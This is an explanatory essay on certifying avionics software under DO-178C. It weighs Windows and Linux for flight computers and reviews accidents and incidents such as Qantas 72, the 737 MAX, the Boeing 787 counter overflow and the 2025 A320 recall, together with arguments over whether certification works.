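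The supplier left all of NT's functions in place but used only those it considered safe. It stayed on Service Pack 4 for several years and planned to study Microsoft's list of changes before accepting a newer version. It found NT's vast number of users reassuring but did not rely on this as evidence for certification.

The same approach would not work for the elevators. A wrapper can turn a wrong output into a missing one, and on a Level D display a missing figure is a minor problem. If Windows stopped sending elevator commands, the wrapper would detect the loss but could not supply the commands. A second computer could take over, but if it also ran Windows, one fault might stop both. If it ran something else, that system would have to be good enough to fly the aircraft, and there would be little reason to run Windows on the first computer.

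The supplier hoped to qualify Windows NT for higher levels and accepted that this would require development data from Microsoft. It had chosen NT partly for cost and partly because so many engineers knew the system. That familiarity helped less than expected, because few of those engineers also understood avionics and rigorous software development. The supplier admitted that desktop products are generally not good candidates for avionics.

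### Windows on a spacecraft and a warship

In April 2026, Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in NASA's Orion spacecraft. The crew used Microsoft Surface Pro tablets for mission operations, photographs, video and office programs. On the second day, the commander, Reid Wiseman, told Mission Control that a tablet had two copies of the email program Outlook and neither worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Microsoft’s spending billions on AI—but even NASA astronauts can’t escape Outlook headaches*, reports that staff on the ground connected to the tablet and got Outlook open. A flight director explained that Outlook sometimes has trouble with its settings when there is no direct network connection. According to heise's *Artemis-2*, a program called Optimus also failed, and Mission Control fixed it.

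Other computers were flying Orion. NASA's *Avionics and Software* describes four flight computer modules, each of which continually checks its own operations. If a module finds a mismatch, it stops all its outputs, resets itself, gets the spacecraft's position from the others and rejoins them within 22 seconds. A fifth computer of a different type, with independently written software, can take over if all four fail. Orion's network reserves capacity for time-critical data and guarantees when each message arrives. Crew videoconferences use the remaining capacity.

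NASA follows its own software rules, not DO-178C, so Orion is no precedent for an airliner, but the division of labour between tablets and flight computers is similar. A tablet that needs an occasional reset is acceptable when nothing critical depends on it, and it gives the crew familiar programs that would take years to write for a flight computer. The incident is also poor evidence against the Windows kernel, because the program that failed was Outlook.

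The US Navy ran Windows NT on a network of computers that helped to control the engines of the cruiser USS Yorktown. In September 1997 a crew member entered a zero in a database. A program tried to divide by it, the failure spread through the network, and the ship lost propulsion for about two and three-quarter hours.

Among people who knew the system, one civilian engineer blamed the choice of NT, while others blamed the control software for accepting the zero. Accounts also differed on whether the ship had to be towed into port. The control software is the more convincing explanation for the original mistake, because a program that divides by zero will fail on VxWorks too. The operating system matters more to what happened next. Partitioning can keep a crashed program from disturbing others on the same computer, but it does not help if those programs need the crashed one's data. A robustness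 test that entered a zero would probably have caught the problem before the ship sailed.

### Could Microsoft build a certifiable Windows?

Microsoft has had the skills to build a small real-time system. Microsoft (1998) announced plans to add hard real-time capabilities to Windows CE, a separate system for small devices. For version 3.0, Microsoft changed the kernel and raised the number of priority levels from 8 to 256, so that developers could control more precisely which task ran first. *The Death of Windows CE Gives Rise to IoT Real-Time*, an article from the add-on industry, also describes Windows CE as having gained a real-time kernel. In 2019 Microsoft bought the maker of ThreadX, another small real-time system, and in 2023 it announced that it would hand ThreadX over to the Eclipse Foundation, which manages open-source projects.

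Adapting the main version of Windows would be much harder. Microsoft would have to determine the maximum running time of every kernel function that a flight program might call, keep third-party drivers out of the kernel, and write requirements for millions of lines of existing code. None of this is impossible in principle, but writing a new kernel would probably be easier.

The commercial case for certifying Windows is weaker than the technical one. Suppose a person-year of Level A work costs $200,000 and manufacturers buy 5,000 flight computers (both figures are invented). Certifying a tenth of Windows, at 1,100 person-years, would add $44,000 to the price of each computer. A competitor's kernel of 200,000 lines would need about 45 person-years and add $1,800. Microsoft would also have to repeat part of the work for each new version, for a market that is tiny compared with its desktop software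 sales.

Trade secrets need not prevent certification. Krodel describes an arrangement in which software vendors give confidential information to the US medical regulator, which uses it to assess devices without showing it to competitors. An aviation authority could do the same, but Microsoft would still have to produce the evidence.

Liability is a further deterrent. Microsoft's licences for embedded editions of Windows have included a clause that forbids use in any system whose malfunction would create a foreseeable risk of injury or death, with aircraft navigation given as an example. Microsoft could negotiate different terms with an aircraft manufacturer, but it would then be accepting that liability in return for very little revenue.

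Aircraft manufacturers have little reason to press for a version of Windows fit for Level A. They would want Windows mainly for its existing programs, its drivers and the many people who know it. But a Level A version would have to block most memory allocation after start-up, exclude almost all existing drivers and drop functions that many desktop programs need.

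## Would Linux, whose source code is open, do better?

The objections to Windows that come from its closed source code do not apply to Linux, but those about size, change and timing do. Anyone may read and edit the Linux kernel, so an applicant can delete functions the aircraft does not need, as Wind River did with VxWorks, and keep one version for as long as the aircraft flies.

Open source code does not come with the requirements and independent review records needed under DO-178C. Zhang and VanderLeest, of the University of Illinois and Boeing, call providing this life-cycle data "a daunting task" for software as large and complex as Linux. Wind River's *Balancing Operating Systems for Safety-Critical Applications* puts the kernel at more than 30 million lines, compared with perhaps 1 million for a real-time operating system. Most of those lines support hardware that a given computer doesn't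 have, so an applicant would compile only a small fraction of them.

### The case for Linux

Far more engineers know Linux than know VxWorks or INTEGRITY-178, and Linux has drivers for a wide range of hardware. Its developers discuss changes in public, so an applicant can find out what changed in a new version and why.

Linux has become better at real-time work too. In an ordinary kernel, an urgent program may have to wait while the kernel finishes a job for a less important one. PREEMPT_RT, a set of changes that developers maintained separately for about 20 years, lets the scheduler interrupt most of that work. It also turns most interrupt handlers into tasks with their own priorities and adds priority inheritance to many of the kernel's locks. In 2024 the kernel's maintainers merged PREEMPT_RT into the main version.

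The Linux Foundation's ELISA project (Enabling Linux in Safety Applications) works on methods and evidence for using Linux where failures are dangerous. Its aerospace group wants Linux in avionics "certified to high design assurance levels" (Weber and Halle, 2026, *Aerospace Working Group 2026 Annual Update*). Boeing, Collins Aerospace, NASA and even Wind River took part in 2025, but the effort is small. An average of 8.7 people attended the group's meetings, and nine contributors made all 295 changes to its shared files that year.

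The group's finished demonstration controls cabin lights, which must respond within 500 milliseconds of someone moving the switch. That is 50 times the deadline of a flight-control program that runs every 10 milliseconds. A monitor built with NASA's Copilot tool checks the logs. The demonstration runs on an emulated computer with a minimal kernel.

*Industry Safety Level(s) vs. Aerospace Use Cases* (Weber, 2025) reports that by November 2025 ELISA had taken cabin lights, a Level D case, through all five steps of its process, while its three cases for Levels A to C were still at the first step, a proposal. *System-Level Safety and Certification Implications of Linux in Airborne Avionics* (Lu, 2026) notes that ELISA explicitly says it cannot produce a certifiable kernel or guarantee compliance with aviation standards.

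### Measuring MC/DC on the kernel

At Level A, an applicant would have to measure MC/DC on the kernel that flies. Zhang, Ren and colleagues, in *Making Linux Fly*, describe the first system for doing this on Linux, which they built at the University of Illinois with money from Boeing. It works in four steps:

1. As the Clang compiler translates the kernel, it adds counters that record how often each piece of code runs. It also adds tables that record which combinations of true and false occur in each decision.
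2. The modified kernel starts on an emulated computer.
3. The researchers run existing test suites.
4. They copy the counters and tables out of the kernel's memory, and a tool turns them into a coverage report.

The last step needed new kernel code. An ordinary program can write its counters to a file in its own directory when it finishes, but a kernel has no such directory, so the researchers made the data available through a pseudo file system, whose "files" are views of the kernel's memory. Some unusual C code in the kernel also made the compiler's new MC/DC feature fail, and the researchers helped the feature's developers fix several of these faults.

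KUnit and kselftest are test suites that come with the kernel, and the Linux Test Project (LTP) is a separate collection. The table gives the results for version 6.11-rc5.

| What ran | Functions | Lines | Branches | MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up only | 28.05% | 19.80% | 13.61% | 4.58% |
| Start-up and KUnit | 30.60% | 22.06% | 15.62% | 5.23% |
| Start-up, KUnit, kselftest and LTP | 39.29% | 29.95% | 22.29% | 9.68% |

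Even when every test suite was run, about 70% of the lines were never executed, so these tests would fall far short of the coverage required at Level C as well as Level A. But the figures are a poor guide to how hard full coverage would be on an aircraft. A companion study at the Linux Plumbers Conference used the kernel's default configuration for x86-64 processors, which includes many features that a flight computer would leave out. The same tests might cover a much larger share of a smaller kernel.

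Programmers wrote these test suites to find bugs, not to check requirements, so even a higher score would earn no coverage credit until somebody wrote requirements for the kernel and traced the tests to them.

The measuring tools need more work too. *Enable Clang's Source-based Code Coverage and MC/DC for x86-64* (Levin, 2025) resubmitted the patches to the kernel's developers as a request for comments, a year after the researchers first proposed them. *Measuring Test Coverage of Kernel Object Code* (Oppelt, 2025) describes another tool from Boeing and Illinois, which measures coverage of the compiled kernel and so helps with Level A's extra check on code that does not trace to the source. Coverage tools can also be wrong, and *DEBCOVDIFF* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues) looks for such errors by comparing two tools' results on the same real programs.

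This research is a clear benefit of open code. A university could not have changed the Windows kernel and published the results without Microsoft's cooperation.

### Linux in aircraft and spacecraft

In Italy, engineers at MBDA and Finmeccanica adapted a Linux system called FIN.X-RTOS to Level D of DO-178B for a European project to develop an unmanned combat aircraft. *A safety critical Linux DO-178B compliant* (Recchia, Di Biagio et al., 2013) describes how the team treated Linux as previously developed software and used its source code to reconstruct the evidence needed for compliance. They applied the PREEMPT_RT real-time patch and kept the whole system in memory. In April 2012, after the fourth and last review, the project's quality staff declared that FIN.X-RTOS complied with all Level D objectives.

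That declaration is weaker evidence than approval in a civil aircraft, because it shows what a military research project accepted. Open code helped the team, but Level D does not require it. The supplier that certified a product on Windows NT at the same level did not have Microsoft's source code.

Linux also flies in civil aircraft. According to the speaker biography in *Using LLVM to Perform Code Coverage on the Linux Kernel* (Wolber, 2025), the speaker, a Boeing engineer, developed "multiple DO-178C certified Linux platforms" now in service on the company's production aircraft. The biography does not give their DO-178C level. A Boeing engineer writing for ELISA says that several private projects have used Linux in aircraft and spacecraft over the past decade, some on platforms "with modest safety criticality", but that companies have publicised only a few.

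As of late 2026, the highest level at which an authority has approved Linux in a civil aircraft does not appear to be public. FIN.X-RTOS and the cabin lights both suggest that its established use is at Level D. A Level C approval may exist, but there is no public evidence of one at Level A or B. Boeing wants to go further and is working to use Linux in numerous safety-critical avionics applications, according to ELISA (2024).

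Outside civil aviation, SpaceX has gone further and runs Linux on the flight computers of its Falcon 9 rocket and Dragon capsule. Dragon has carried astronauts since May 2020. Radiation in space can change a value in a computer's memory, so several computers do the same calculations and compare results. If one computer's result differs, the others keep running while it restarts and resynchronizes with them.

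This offers much less protection from a mistake in the shared kernel, as with any set of computers that run the same program. SpaceX has shown that a skilled company can fly people with Linux when it controls the hardware, the kernel and the programs. But a few crewed flights a year cannot show that the kernel fails as rarely as an airliner needs.

DO-178C does not govern Dragon, which is not a type-certificated aircraft. NASA certified the capsule to carry its astronauts under its own rules, and it accepts much more risk than an airline could. For the commercial crew programme, NASA's limit on the risk of losing the crew from any cause was 1 in 270 per mission.

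### Does Linux's design rule out Levels A and B?

Lu, who works for a company in Shanghai, wrote the preprint for new aviation firms whose engineers come from consumer electronics and robotics and already know Linux. The first version, *The Hidden Risks of Using Linux in Aviation Systems* (2026), appeared on 4 March and listed eight "fundamental architectural deficiencies". By the seventh version, on 20 April, Lu was calling them "risk factors" and had softened much of the wording.

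| Subject | First version | Seventh version |
|---|---|---|
| Linux as a whole | "Inherently incompatible" with certifiable aircraft systems | "Substantial certification risk" |
| Time spent in kernel code that the scheduler cannot interrupt | "Analytically unbounded" | "Difficult to bound analytically" |
| The kernel's habit of rearranging memory | "Fundamentally conflicts" with DO-178C | "Can be at odds with certification expectations" |
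| Work needed on the code | "Rewriting vast portions of the kernel" | "Reworking substantial portions of the kernel" |
| Tools that build the kernel | The applicant must qualify every tool that can affect the software | The applicant must qualify a tool only when relying on its output without checking it |

The sixth version, *System-Level Safety and Certification Implications of Using Linux in Airborne Avionics* (2026), already discussed risk in its conclusion, but still stated that nobody could "engineer away" the problem with small or moderate changes. The last row of the table corrects a factual error as well as the tone, since applicants routinely use unqualified compilers and verify the output.

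Three of the eight reasons are mainly about cost: the size of the kernel, the number of build tools and the constant stream of patches. An applicant can freeze a version and decline later patches, as users of certified systems do, though adding a security fix then requires new verification. Lu treats the kernel's lack of written requirements as part of the size problem, but the applicant can write the requirements by studying the code.

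The bill would be large. Embedded Computing Design's *The State of Safety Certification of Platforms* estimates that certifying one line of code at Level A may take two to three hours. Suppose engineers cut the kernel down to 500,000 lines (an invented figure). The work would take

500,000 × 2 to 3 hours = 1 to 1.5 million hours,

or about 570 to 850 person-years at 1,760 hours a year. At the same rate, a kernel of 100,000 lines would take 114 to 170.

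Lu's arguments about timing and isolation come closer to showing that certifying Linux is impossible. PREEMPT_RT shortens typical delays, but some kernel code still blocks the scheduler, and interrupts, network traffic and memory housekeeping can still take time from an urgent program. Lu is right that PREEMPT_RT does not supply the upper limit on delays that a Level A timing analysis needs, but that does not prove that no limit exists. Engineers can remove the network code, fix the number of tasks and allocate all memory at start-up, which leaves fewer sources of delay to analyse.

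In the first version, Lu claimed that much of this activity continues even under a strict fixed configuration, citing the feature that moves data between banks of memory on large computers. But engineers can leave that feature out when they compile the kernel. Lu also reasoned from documents and standards, without measuring delays or building a prototype, so the preprint cannot show how far a stripped-down kernel would fall short.

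The isolation argument has a similar weakness. The seventh version says that DO-178C forbids one component from corrupting another's code, data or devices. This is more accurate than the first version, which said that the standard requires each partition's physical memory to stay fixed. Linux can move a program's data to another part of memory without corrupting it, provided that the kernel code doing so is correct. The applicant would need Level A evidence for that code and for every kernel driver, because a faulty driver can overwrite anything in the kernel. Windows has the same problem, but the applicant can read most Linux drivers and rewrite them.

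The best argument in Lu's preprint is that Linux with fixed memory, few drivers and a fixed schedule would be a heavily altered system that needs its own certification evidence. It would no longer run many ordinary Linux programs or accept ordinary updates without more work, and those are the main reasons to choose Linux. This makes a good case that Linux is a poor choice at Levels A and B, but it does not show that certification is impossible.

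### Linux beside a certified system

Partitioning allows programs on one computer to have different software levels, so a manufacturer can keep many of Linux's advantages by running it in a separate partition from the critical software.

The partitioning comes from a hypervisor, a small program beneath the operating systems that gives each its own share of the computer. Flight control could run on a real-time operating system in a Level A partition while Linux handles maintenance records in a Level D partition. The Boeing engineer writing for ELISA describes a proof of concept of this kind, with Linux running on Xen, a hypervisor that provided ARINC 653 partitioning.

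If Linux runs in the maintenance slot of the 40-millisecond schedule described earlier and its kernel crashes, flight control still starts on time, as it did when the maintenance program was stuck in a loop. Even when Linux is rearranging its memory or handling a burst of network traffic, it can use only its own memory and its own 5 milliseconds, so most of Lu's objections no longer apply to flight control.

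This works only if Linux has no other way to reach the critical software:

- **The hypervisor** must meet Level A, like any software that protects a Level A partition.
- **Devices** such as network cards can write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty Linux driver could direct a card to overwrite flight-control data, so the hardware must check these accesses too, with settings that only the hypervisor can change.
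- **Other processor cores** can interfere with flight control if Linux runs on them, so the applicant must limit and test that effect.
- **Messages** from Linux may be wrong, late or missing. Flight control has to check them and be able to work without them.

Containers, a common way to separate programs on Linux servers, do not provide this protection. Lu points out that all containers on a computer share one Linux kernel, so a kernel fault can affect every program. Linux therefore has to run on top of the partitioning software.

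Extra partitions also add work. Wind River's *Hidden Certification Cost of Ad Hoc Virtualization in Integrated Modular Avionics* warns that giving each application its own virtual machine without careful planning can lengthen the schedule and require more verification. Wind River sells partitioning software, but the concern is reasonable because each copy of Linux needs configuration records and evidence for its assurance level. Several programs at low assurance levels can share one copy if all of them failing together would still be a minor failure.

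A hypervisor could host Windows in the same way, but with Linux the manufacturer can remove unneeded parts, read the drivers' source code and keep fixing the system after outside support ends.

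## Does certification keep flight-control software safe?

The best-known argument for DO-178C is that no accident investigator has blamed the loss of an airliner in passenger service on certified software that failed to meet its requirements. The claim is well supported, but people often shorten it in ways that make it less accurate.

### What the safety record covers

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, wrote that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* gives the most precise version of this claim and credits it to a 2011 conference paper by Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C. Daniels made the same claim about any "software fault" in a message of 26 October 2018, which Thomas (2018) answered in *A small taste of what we're up against*. Three days after that message,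 the first of two Boeing 737 MAX crashes occurred when the aircraft's flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for regulating AI, write that the record still holds, but their source is Rushby's paper, which is seven years older than that crash.

The safety record depends on which accidents are counted. Counting only passenger flights leaves out an Airbus A400M military transport that crashed near Seville on a test flight in 2015, killing four people. An error during software installation had erased data that the control computers of three engines needed. Counting only lost aircraft also leaves out accidents that injured people but did not destroy the aeroplane.

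The largest omission is software that meets its requirements when the requirements are wrong. In the ground-spoiler example earlier, the spoilers rise if either the left or the right wheels carry weight, but the Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in September 1993 needed weight on both main landing gear legs before its spoilers and thrust reversers would deploy. They deployed late, the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. In São Paulo in 2007, an A320 pilot pulled back only one of the two thrust levers after landing. The software did not activate devices that slow the aircraft because, under its requirements, both levers had to be back first, and 199 people died. Other factors contributed to both accidents, and neither counts against the claim because the software met its requirements.

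Even with these exclusions, the record is impressive. Rushby describes one origin of the one-in-a-billion target. An earlier generation of jets had about one serious accident per million flight hours, failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, and regulators assumed 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The target therefore allows about one accident from system failures in every ten million hours. If airliners have flown roughly a billion hours since DO-178B appeared, that would allow about 100 such accidents. No airliner lost in that time fits the precise version of the claim. But the hours are spread over many aircraft types and software versions, so they are much weaker evidence about any one program.

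### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched its nose down without a command from the pilots. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report in 2011.

The trouble began when one of the three units that supply the flight-control computers with airspeed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) started sending brief false values. The investigators concluded that the unit had probably labelled one measurement as another, so the computers could read an altitude as an angle of attack of about 50 degrees.

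Airbus had expected occasional spikes and designed an algorithm to filter them out. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The computer compares the three angles of attack. If they agree, it uses the average of the first two.
2. If one of those two suddenly differs from the rest, the computer ignores new readings for 1.2 seconds and keeps using the last good value.
3. After 1.2 seconds, it goes back to averaging the current readings.

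A single short spike was over before step 3. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, it went straight into the average. Readings of 50 and 2 degrees average 26 degrees, which would mean that the wing was about to stall or already had. The computer then pushed the nose down, as its designers had specified for a stall. The monitoring channel didn't stop the command, because it used the same algorithm.

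This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The investigators found that Airbus's safety assessment and other development work had not fully considered frequent spikes from one unit. A tester could have exposed the fault in a few seconds by sending two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, but would have had to think of that pattern first. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, but the investigators never established why the sensor unit malfunctioned.

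### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To counter this, Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

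On Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, that sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots raised it again, and after a few seconds MCAS started over. Another false reading started the same sequence on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the software implemented its requirements correctly both times.

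The mistake came earlier, in the hazard assessment, where Boeing graded an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but had not simulated a failed sensor. In the accidents, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with warnings about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to work out what was wrong while all of this was happening.

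The grade made relying on one sensor look acceptable, because a single failure is allowed to cause a major condition but not a catastrophic one. DO-178C takes the grade and the system requirements as given, so more reviews or better test coverage of the MCAS code would have confirmed that it pushed the nose down when the sensor reading was high.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree too much. It activates only once for each high angle of attack, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

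### The Boeing 787's 248-day counter

In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch off all electrical power on their Boeing 787s at least once every 120 days. Laboratory tests had shown that the control units for the aircraft's generators would shut down after 248 days of continuous power. If the four main units had been started at the same time, they would all shut down at once, even in flight, and the aircraft would lose all alternating-current power. The FAA warned that the pilots could then lose control.

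The cause was a counter in the software that ran out of room. The FAA did not give its size, but the time matches a common one. A signed 32-bit whole number can count up to just under 2³¹. If it increases by one every hundredth of a second, it overflows after

2³¹ / (100 × 60 × 60 × 24) ≈ 248.6 days.

Level A reviewers look for this kind of fault when they check whether a number can become too large for its variable. The public documents don't explain why nobody noticed it earlier. A likely reason is that no requirement stated how long the unit had to run without a restart, so 248 days seemed outside normal use. Testers can find such a fault without waiting 248 days by starting the counter just below its limit.

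The counter also shows why a long run without failures can mislead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a program with a smaller counter that works 65,535 times in a row and is certain to fail the next time. Extra copies don't help if they all started counting at the same moment. No 787 is known to have lost power this way in flight, but the plane's three flight-control modules had a problem similar to that of the generator controllers. All three could reset at once after 22 days of continuous power, and in 2016 the FAA ordered regular restarts.

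### The Airbus A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records. The autopilot was flying and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the dive probably happened while control was switching from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another.

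Four weeks later, Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) warned airlines that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to fix affected aircraft before their next flight. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of Airbus's fleet in service, according to *Single Event Upset*, a page from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC. Most airlines went back to the previous version, L103+, which mechanics could load quickly. But about 1,000 older jets needed new hardware, according to Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025).

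The suspected trigger is a bit flip. A high-energy particle from space, or one created when such a particle hits the atmosphere, can strike a chip and change a stored 0 to a 1. Engineers have known about this for decades. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains the usual defences. Error-correcting memory repairs many flips, but it does not protect the processor's own registers. Several channels can do the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong. Software can also keep extra copies of important values. The A380's landing gear software, which Daniels helped to write, stored three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted, and repaired a damaged copy from the other two.

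The explanation is still provisional. New York magazine's *The Mysterious Case of the JetBlue Flight That Went Into Free Fall* (August 2026) reported that engineers had found no physical damage to the computers. Airbus concluded that a flipped bit had probably caused a false calculation and that L104 had failed to catch it. The NTSB had not yet published its final report at that time. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (July 2026) is more cautious and calls the ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor". It also lets airlines install later ELAC versions that do not have the problem.

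A solar flare was probably not the cause. The University of Surrey found that radiation at the aircraft's altitude was normal that day and that a large increase came only on 11 November. A particle could still have flipped a bit, because particles also strike chips on ordinary days. The normal radiation level suggests that L104 was vulnerable in everyday conditions, which would be a more serious software problem than vulnerability only during a flare.

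The changes in L104 are not public. Daniels guesses that it added a function that the other channels did not check and that kept too few copies of critical data. Thales, which makes the ELAC, told Reuters that it was not responsible for that function's software, according to a post in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a discussion among safety engineers. The same post calls it baffling that the developers got the design right and then got it wrong in a later version. If Airbus's account is correct, the analysis of what the update could affect missed something important, because the earlier version was safe enough to reinstall.

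### Where the faults entered

| Case | Where the fault entered | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | The requirement for the spike filter, which the safety assessment did not question; faulty hardware set it off | A robustness test with repeated spikes |
| 737 MAX | The system safety assessment, and then the requirements based on it | Simulator tests with every warning that a failed sensor sets off |
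| 787 generator controllers | The code, or a missing requirement for running time | A review for overflow, or a test that starts the counter near its limit |
| A320 elevator computers | Probably hardware, with a software design that did not contain the error | An analysis of bit flips when the software changed |

In 2011 Rushby wrote that essentially all failures of flight software came from improper requirements and none from programming errors. Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX fit that description. The 787 counter may be an exception, and too little is public about the A320 computers to say whether their requirements were at fault. Rushby places the weak point between the system requirements, which engineers develop under ARP4754, and the high-level software requirements, where DO-178C begins to apply.

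Published accident reports are a biased sample, because companies rarely disclose the faults they find themselves. Still, the pattern is consistent with DO-178C working well on code and less well on requirements. Testers compare a program with its requirements, so they find most places where the two differ. If a requirement is wrong, they usually check for the wrong result.

### The critics' case

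Good results under DO-178C do not prove that its objectives caused them. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) found no public data on how many defects remained in Level A software, how the levels differed, or what any single objective contributed. The closest evidence was Andy German's analysis of software for the C-130J military transport. German used tools that search code for faults without running it and found no significant difference between Levels A and B. These tools detect only some kinds of fault, so they may have missed benefits of Level A's extra testing.

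Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to Level D. Another would take the same program to Level C, then B, then A, recording the effort and the defects found at each step. This would at least show what each level adds. But the results would depend on the program chosen, since code not written for aircraft may contain more mistakes than code from an experienced avionics team.

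Rushby raises a more theoretical difficulty. The safety rules limit how often failures may happen, and it is not obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. Rushby's answer builds on the chance, discussed earlier, that a program has no dangerous fault at all, which Rushby calls being perfect:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

The chance that software fails is the chance that it is imperfect multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and rely on tests to keep the second factor low. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so safety depends on the first factor. To meet a target of 10⁻⁹, DO-178B would have to leave a dangerous flaw in only one program in a billion, and Rushby does not believe it does. Judging from incidents up to 2011, Rushby put the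 failure rate of recent software at perhaps 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse. If extensive testing of the whole aircraft already keeps the second factor below 10⁻³, DO-178B may reduce the first to only about 10⁻⁴. Rushby treats this as a rough sketch, partly because it mixes failures per hour with failures per use.

The lack of stated reasons also makes it hard to improve the objectives. An applicant may replace a method with another that serves the same intent, but DO-178C seldom states it. Rushby gives MC/DC as an example. It makes testing more thorough, forces engineers to write requirements detailed enough to produce the tests, and exposes code that can never run. A tool that generates tests directly from the code could achieve the first purpose but miss the other two. Daniels also worries that if companies try to save money without knowing which objectives matter, they may remove one that has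 been preventing accidents.

John Knight, who ran the multi-version programming experiment with Leveson, and Jonathan Rowanhill argued in 2016 that a safety standard should explain the reasons for its requirements, because otherwise neither its users nor its authors can judge whether following it is enough. Holloway of NASA has made the same argument.

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of certification can point to decades of results in aviation, a record that few competing methods can match. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* concludes that nearly 30 years of service show DO-178B and DO-178C to be sufficient for software. In a published reply, Littlewood and Strigini reject the paper's claim to offer proof of safety before software enters service. They argue that nobody can demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability in advance and that probability still helps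 people decide whether a risk is tolerable. Their argument is stronger, because a good record for past aircraft cannot by itself establish the failure rate of a new program.

Many factors besides DO-178C also contribute to this safety record. Thomas lists several reasons why aviation is a special case: a manufacturer may not survive a series of crashes, investigators study every lost aircraft in detail, and designers spend heavily on backup systems. Rushby adds that the companies are experienced and that the industry is cautious and changes its designs slowly. Pilots have also rescued aircraft. When a sensor unit gave a Boeing 777 false data near Perth in 2005, the pilot disconnected the autopilot and landed normally.

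These other explanations make DO-178C's contribution harder to measure, but they don't show that it is small. They are also a reason for caution about using it elsewhere, because a new company that meets every objective may lack the experience and close supervision that helped older ones. Rushby was concerned about this in 2011, when manufacturers were outsourcing more of their software and watching their suppliers less closely.

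The process also improves requirements, though it cannot guarantee that they are correct. In the earlier elevator example, a review of the requirements exposed the jump at 300 knots before anyone wrote code. No one can know how many accidents such discoveries have prevented.

Holloway, one of the critics, worked with Graydon to reconstruct part of the missing argument. They showed that DO-178C's objectives can form a coherent argument that a program meets its requirements, but not that the committee reasoned this way. The argument also assumes that the system requirements are right, and on the 737 MAX they were wrong.

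### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Engineers usually call it a safety case when the subject is safety. It consists of claims, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. For the elevator limit, an applicant might claim that the software never commands more than 10 degrees above 300 knots. The evidence could be tests on the flight computer and a proof about the formula. In the reasoning, the applicant would have to state that the airspeed reading is correct, and a reviewer could then ask what happens if it isn't. Asking the same question about angle of attack might have exposed the gap in Qantas 72's filter.

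Rushby thinks that a safety case, an argument written for one system, could give stronger assurance at lower cost because engineers would focus on what that system needs. They could also use new methods without waiting years for a committee to revise a standard. But people can write a persuasive argument for a dangerous system. After a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and 14 people died, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. A standard also draws on the experience of many companies, while a safety case may be one person's work.

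The two approaches can work together. Rushby would keep the objectives but publish the argument behind them, and would use automated tools to check system requirements before programmers start. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports a small trial of such tools on six car functions in which researchers planted 48 errors. Human reviewers and two tools each found all 48, but a tool based on mathematical proof also found an error that nobody had planted, and it took 60 to 80% less time. One author works for the company that makes the tool, and planted errors may be easier to find than an assumption that everyone shares.

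### Overarching Properties

The FAA has backed a shorter alternative called the Overarching Properties, which a group from government and industry began to develop in the mid-2010s. Instead of meeting 71 objectives, an applicant would show that a product has three properties:

- **Intent:** the behaviour that the engineers have defined is correct and complete compared with what people actually want from the product.
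- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Intent covers the stage at which the 737 MAX went wrong, since nobody wanted a system that would keep pushing the nose down because of one bad sensor. Innocuity is the hard part for a large operating system such as Windows or Linux, because the applicant would have to show that millions of lines of code the aircraft does not need could do no harm. The properties would allow new kinds of evidence for this, but the applicant would still have to provide evidence.

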